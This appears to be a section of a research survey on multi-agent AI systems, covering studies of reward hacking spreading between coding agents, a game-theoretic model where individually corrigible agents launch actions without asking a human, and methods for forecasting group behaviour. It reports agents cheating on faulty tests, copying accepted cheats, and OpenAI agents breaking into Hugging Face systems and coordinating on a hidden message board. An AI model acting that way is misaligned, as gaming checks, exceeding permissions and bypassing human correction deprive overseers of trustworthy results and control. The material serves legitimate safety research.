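An agent in a team can also see how the other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly.

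Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. Belonging to a team may have made the agents less honest.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence that appeared only in the team instructions. It said that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the sentence was added to their instructions, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 when it was removed from theirs. The sentence apparently suggested to the agents that passing the tests was what counted, even though the rule against cheating was still in place.

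Teammates made a difference from the second round on, when agents could read earlier submissions. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record and varied their number:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
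|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Rare misconduct is more serious in a large team. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat 25% of the time in a team of 4 and 69% of the time in a team of 16. If the system accepts that one cheat and the other agents can read it, their honesty when working alone no longer offers much protection.

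Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents still cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

Vaid suggests that agents take the "accepted" label as permission to cheat and also learn from the record how to do it. Ordinary peer pressure may play a smaller part. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, nearly as many as the 84 of 84 that copied it from a teammate.

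The effect was strongest while agents stayed on one problem or in one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code without labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

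Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but not all Claude models resist copying cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheat and found that even small open models could spread cheating to stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in those tests.

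Something similar may have happened among the OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission. Anderson describes how they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test and shared methods on a hidden message board. One agent gave "peers doing it" in its reasoning as a reason to continue. Anderson warns against reading too much into this, because an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals.

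### How fair are the comparisons?

Vaid's one sentence is a reason to re-examine the other studies, because a team's prompts always differ from a single agent's. For example, a coder in a team receives instructions for a module, while a single agent receives the whole task. Shen and colleagues narrowed the difference by giving the single agent the list of roles, and Srinivasan and colleagues did so by also testing a single agent with two extra sentences about safety. Neither step rules out that some phrase in the team prompts contributed to the results.

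The conflicts are also artificial. Researchers chose goals that could not all be met, or provided too few resources for everyone, because otherwise there would be little to measure. The results show what teams tend to prioritize when they have to choose, but a software team with an ordinary assignment may go weeks without facing such a choice.

Some of these findings have been tested on a wider range of models than others. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from three developers, and teams nearly always did worse than the coordinator until they had better instructions or tools. The evidence that teams are less ethical than their members comes almost entirely from Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no others, and Shen and colleagues found no clear gap with OpenAI's models. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model.

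### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) use a mathematical model to study whether agents that are each corrigible, meaning they accept human correction, will still accept it as a group. Using a mathematical model avoids the problem of prompts.

They start from an existing model with one agent. The agent can take an action, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The action is worth $u$ to both agent and human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows $u$ but sometimes makes mistakes, approving the action with probability $e^{u/\beta}/(1+e^{u/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The agent is unsure about $u$ and believes it follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Asking lets the agent benefit from what the human knows, at the risk of a wrong answer.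 Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent prefers to ask exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the agent asks when $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide without asking.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Whatever the campaigns earn goes to everyone equally, so the agents share a reward. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the result is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. These are the values that agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order:

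| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. But the only equilibrium without randomised choices is for both agents to launch without asking.

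The reason is that the second campaign changes what each agent's decision is worth. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign adds

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4\,(u_1 - u_2).$$

Agent 1 expects $z$ to be 0.384. Because the variance of $z$ is 0.32, agent 1 would ask the manager only if it expected $z$ to be at most 0.16. If it asked, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 thinks will lose money, and launching prevents that. Agent 2 reasons in the same way about campaign 1.

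The problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. Then $z$ equals $u_1$, the other agent does not affect the calculation, and agents that accept correction alone also accept it in a group of any size. But even a small bonus for running both campaigns can change this. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 would ask, but if the other agent launches, a bonus of 0.15 raises that value to 0.55 and the first agent launches too.

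The example works only if the agents disagree about which campaign is good and the manager is fallible. If the manager always picked the best option, asking could never have a lower expected value than launching. The agents also choose at the same time and can't communicate.

Letting the agents talk would help in some cases. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two nations' AI systems facing a cyber crisis, with separate payoffs. Each gets 6 if both ask their governments first and 3 if both act immediately, while a system that asks when the other acts gets 2. As in the stag hunt, both asking and both acting are equilibria, so the systems could agree to ask. In the advertising example, an agreement to ask would not hold, because agent 1 still expects more from launching when agent 2 asks (0.41 against 0.39). For such an agreement to hold, the agents would have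 to change each other's minds about the campaigns.

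## How well can group behaviour be forecast?

Agrawal and colleagues could calculate what their two advertising agents would do because they wrote a table of every payoff in advance. Nobody has such a table for agents that trade in a complicated market or write software together, but researchers can sometimes estimate one by running the agents in different combinations and recording each agent's payoff.

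### Estimating a game by simulation

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on this method. The researcher picks a few candidate policies, simulates each combination many times, averages the payoffs, and looks for equilibria in the resulting table.

Their worked example is an auction in which three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays its own bid. Every bidder offers a fixed share of what the next item would add to the value of its holdings, and the candidate policies are to offer 30%, 50% or 70%. A low bid makes each win more profitable but wins less often. The bidders are interchangeable, so there are only ten distinct combinations, and Wellman and colleagues simulated each one 10,000 times. This table shows some of a bidder's average payoffs:

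| The other two offer | Offer 30% | Offer 50% | Offer 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% each | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 50% each | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 70% each | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

The only equilibrium without randomised choices is for everyone to offer 30%, so that is the forecast. To measure how far any other combination is from equilibrium, researchers use its regret, the most that any agent could gain by switching alone:

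$$\epsilon = \max_i \max_{s_i'} \left[u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s average payoff, $s_i$ is its policy, $s_i'$ is a policy it could switch to, and $s_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. If everyone offers 70%, the regret is 7.9. If everyone offers 50%, it is only 0.1. Suppose a bidder's payoff typically varies by 30 points from one simulation to the next. An average over 10,000 simulations then has a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger than the 0.1 regret, so whether offering 50% counts as a second equilibrium could depend on chance.

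The number of combinations also grows quickly. With $n$ interchangeable agents and $k$ policies it is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

which is about 10 million for 20 agents and 10 policies. Researchers therefore simulate some combinations and estimate the rest. In the auction, one could estimate the payoff from offering 40% against two bidders who offer 30% by averaging the payoffs from offering 30% and 50%. That gives 47.9, but simulation gives 50.5. The error doesn't matter here because both figures are below 51.5, but it is larger than the differences that decide the best reply in the table's other two rows.

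The forecast also covers only the policies on the list. A bidder that planned for the later auctions might beat all three.

When there are several equilibria, the method finds them but doesn't show which one the agents will reach. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two agents prefer different concerts but would rather go together than apart, so going together to either concert is an equilibrium. One remedy, borrowed from evolutionary theory, is to simulate a population in which policies with higher rewards become more common, then count how many starting mixtures of policies lead to each equilibrium. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag spreads only if more than three quarters of the population already does it. If all starting mixtures were equally likely, the forecast would be a 25% chance of stag. This figure depends heavily on that assumption, and real agents rarely start from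 a random mixture.

Agents that keep learning may develop policies that aren't in the table. A popular extension, PSRO, repeatedly trains new policies against the ones already in the table, adds them, and solves the larger game. The forecast then covers more policies, but the theorems on non-convergence still apply, so the agents may never settle at an equilibrium.

This method's accuracy is hard to measure, partly because researchers have often used it to explain contests that were already over. For example, it helped to explain why sellers in a 2003 trading competition were prone to ruinous price cuts. Such explanations are useful, but explaining a known result is a much easier test than forecasting one.

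### Predicting a team's score

A statistical model can forecast a group's performance without a payoff table. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models from three companies completed tasks on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two. The researchers fitted an equation for the score to the results from 260 configurations.

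The predictors included the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score on the task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn and the amount of duplicated work. On configurations left out of the fitting, the full equation explained 37% of the variation in scores, while a version with only ability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36%. The coordination measures may have added so little because the researchers used one fixed value for each kind of team, which can't distinguish between two teams of the same kind.

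The equation was better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting their scores. It picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for an equation based on ability alone. Choosing is easier because a forecast that is 10 points too high for every arrangement still puts them in the right order.

However, those held-out configurations used the same benchmarks and models as the rest. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web browsing, the equation made identical forecasts for all three because they had the same ability rating. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team beat them with every model. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team also did worse than a single agent.

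The main finding is that teams help less as the single agent gets better. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%, above which adding agents tends to do harm. These are the average scores, with the best of the four kinds of team chosen afterwards:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
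| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |

The rule correctly predicts the direction of the effect on five of the six benchmarks, but not its size. Single agents did about equally well on the first three, yet the gains from using a team ranged from less than 1 point to 28. Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to whether a task can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another searches company filings. To craft a wall in *Minecraft*, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

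The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than the researchers suggest. The term that measures shrinking gains, which combines the single-agent score with the number of agents, is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The single-agent score on its own remains significant, but that shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well.

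All of this concerns performance. The equation predicts the share of tasks completed, so developers can't use it to predict whether a team will collude, cheat or ignore a safety problem. Any cheating that a benchmark's grader accepted would count as a completed task.

### Tests among strangers

Testing agents with unfamiliar partners gives more information about how they behave. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces about 85 such tests in 21 simulated worlds. Agents first train together in a world for a billion steps, then play in the same world with bots they have never met, which were trained to have particular habits. In some tests the agents outnumber the bots, to see whether they still cooperate when a few strangers are present. In others the agents are the minority and have to adapt to how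 the bots behave.

High training scores often didn't carry over to games with unfamiliar agents. In versions of the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two learning methods did about as well in training with a shared reward as with individual rewards. Among unfamiliar agents, the agents trained on the shared reward did much worse, scoring closer to agents that acted at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that defected could exploit them.

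Agents trained on shared rewards did worse overall, but in a game called Clean Up they were the only ones that learned to do significantly better than random. Agents in this game earn rewards for picking berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The bots also earned more on average when they played with shared-reward agents. A developer who cared about everybody's results could therefore prefer shared-reward agents despite their lower overall scores.

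Some tests filled every role with copies of one trained agent. In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, agents trained by one method did well with each other and with bots, but poorly with copies of themselves. Some had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

Later contests used the same approach. In one from 2023, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), teams submitted agents for four worlds and the organisers tested them in 51 hidden scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best baseline, which came from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the tests. But the winner used hand-written rules for particular worlds. A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (2025), found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation. Even a good result among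 strangers can therefore be a poor guide to how cooperative an agent is.

For the 2024 contest, which moved to language models, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues gave every entrant the same small model, Gemma 2, and let them change only the code around it (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025). The agents had to haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike, or negotiate an alliance between two villages. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.43 in the hidden scenarios, and only five clearly beat a simple "rational" agent. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, which Smith and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting.

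The organisers partly predicted which scenarios would be hard. Before the contest, they labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation or coordination. Statistical models based on the labels, the setting and the agent's role also predicted scores better than a constant guess, which is a weak baseline.

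Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so the scores are out of date. The drop in scores from development to evaluation is still a good reason to keep some scenarios hidden.

### From a few agents to many

Testing a small group can give a misleading forecast for a larger one, as the auction shows. With three bidders, it is an equilibrium for everyone to offer 30%. When Wellman and colleagues simulated five bidders, each earned 37.6 if they all offered 30%, but one that switched to 50% earned 39.2. A second bidder then gained by switching too, earning 36.3 instead of 32.0, but both switchers were now worse off than if everyone had kept to 30%. Adding two bidders had turned a stable arrangement into a social dilemma, presumably because a low bid is less likely to win against four rivals than against two.

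Trends can also reverse. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) studied agents that build web applications and found that tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. Extrapolating from teams of two, four and six agents would have missed the rise.

Kim and colleagues ran into trouble with extrapolation as well. From teams of up to four agents, they estimated that the number of reasoning turns grows as

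$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. They concluded that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. Yet when they varied the team size for two models on web browsing, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The formula fitted the average number of turns very closely, but turns turned out to be a poor substitute for performance.

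Trials with few agents are especially misleading when the agents share a limited resource. Trivedi and colleagues note that one agent taking too much may do no harm, but it can be disastrous when many do. The same pattern appeared in Ezaki and colleagues' task when agents crowded onto the larger server.

Extrapolation worked much better in Flint and colleagues' naming game, because an agent's memory stays the same length at any population size. Adding agents changes how often each history occurs but doesn't produce any that aren't already in the table. De Marzo and colleagues' rule for agreement is less reliable, because the majority force it depends on changes with group size.

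### Do groups need their own safety tests?

Most of these methods forecast scores or choices in simple games, so it is still unclear how a developer should forecast whether a team will behave safely. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that testing single agents isn't enough. Their strongest evidence is that the gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend across models.

Two surveys give more general reasons to expect group behaviour to be hard to forecast. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that prediction gets harder as agents depend more on each other, because one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through many later steps. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's design and training objective don't determine its behaviour, so researchers have to observe agents in the settings where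 they act. These arguments don't show how often groups behave unexpectedly.

The opposing view is that many of the reported gaps come from prompts and badly designed teams. The best evidence is that a few extra instructions raised the scores of Paliskara and colleagues' clinic teams from well below the coordinator's original score to well above it. Vaid's finding that one sentence explained the cheating in the first round also supports it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same prompts for every arrangement, and that tuning them might change the results.

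Srinivasan and colleagues' own experiments support both sides. Using their safety document and safety lead together closed the sepsis gap even in runs at the 10th percentile of safety scores, so the gap was not a fixed property of teams.

The sceptics may well be right about what causes many of the gaps, but group tests are still necessary. Paliskara and colleagues wrote their instructions after studying how the teams had failed. A fix may also work on one task but not another, as the safety lead on its own did, so the repaired team needs testing too. The sceptics' evidence does change how to interpret a failed test. The result applies to a particular model with particular prompts in a particular team, and blaming the model is premature until somebody has varied the prompts and the team.

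A developer can't test every possible team of agents, and results from a team of eight coding agents and a manager may not apply to a team of thirty, or to the same nine agents with a new prompt. The safest choice is to test the team that will be used, at its full size, and to test it again when its members or instructions change.
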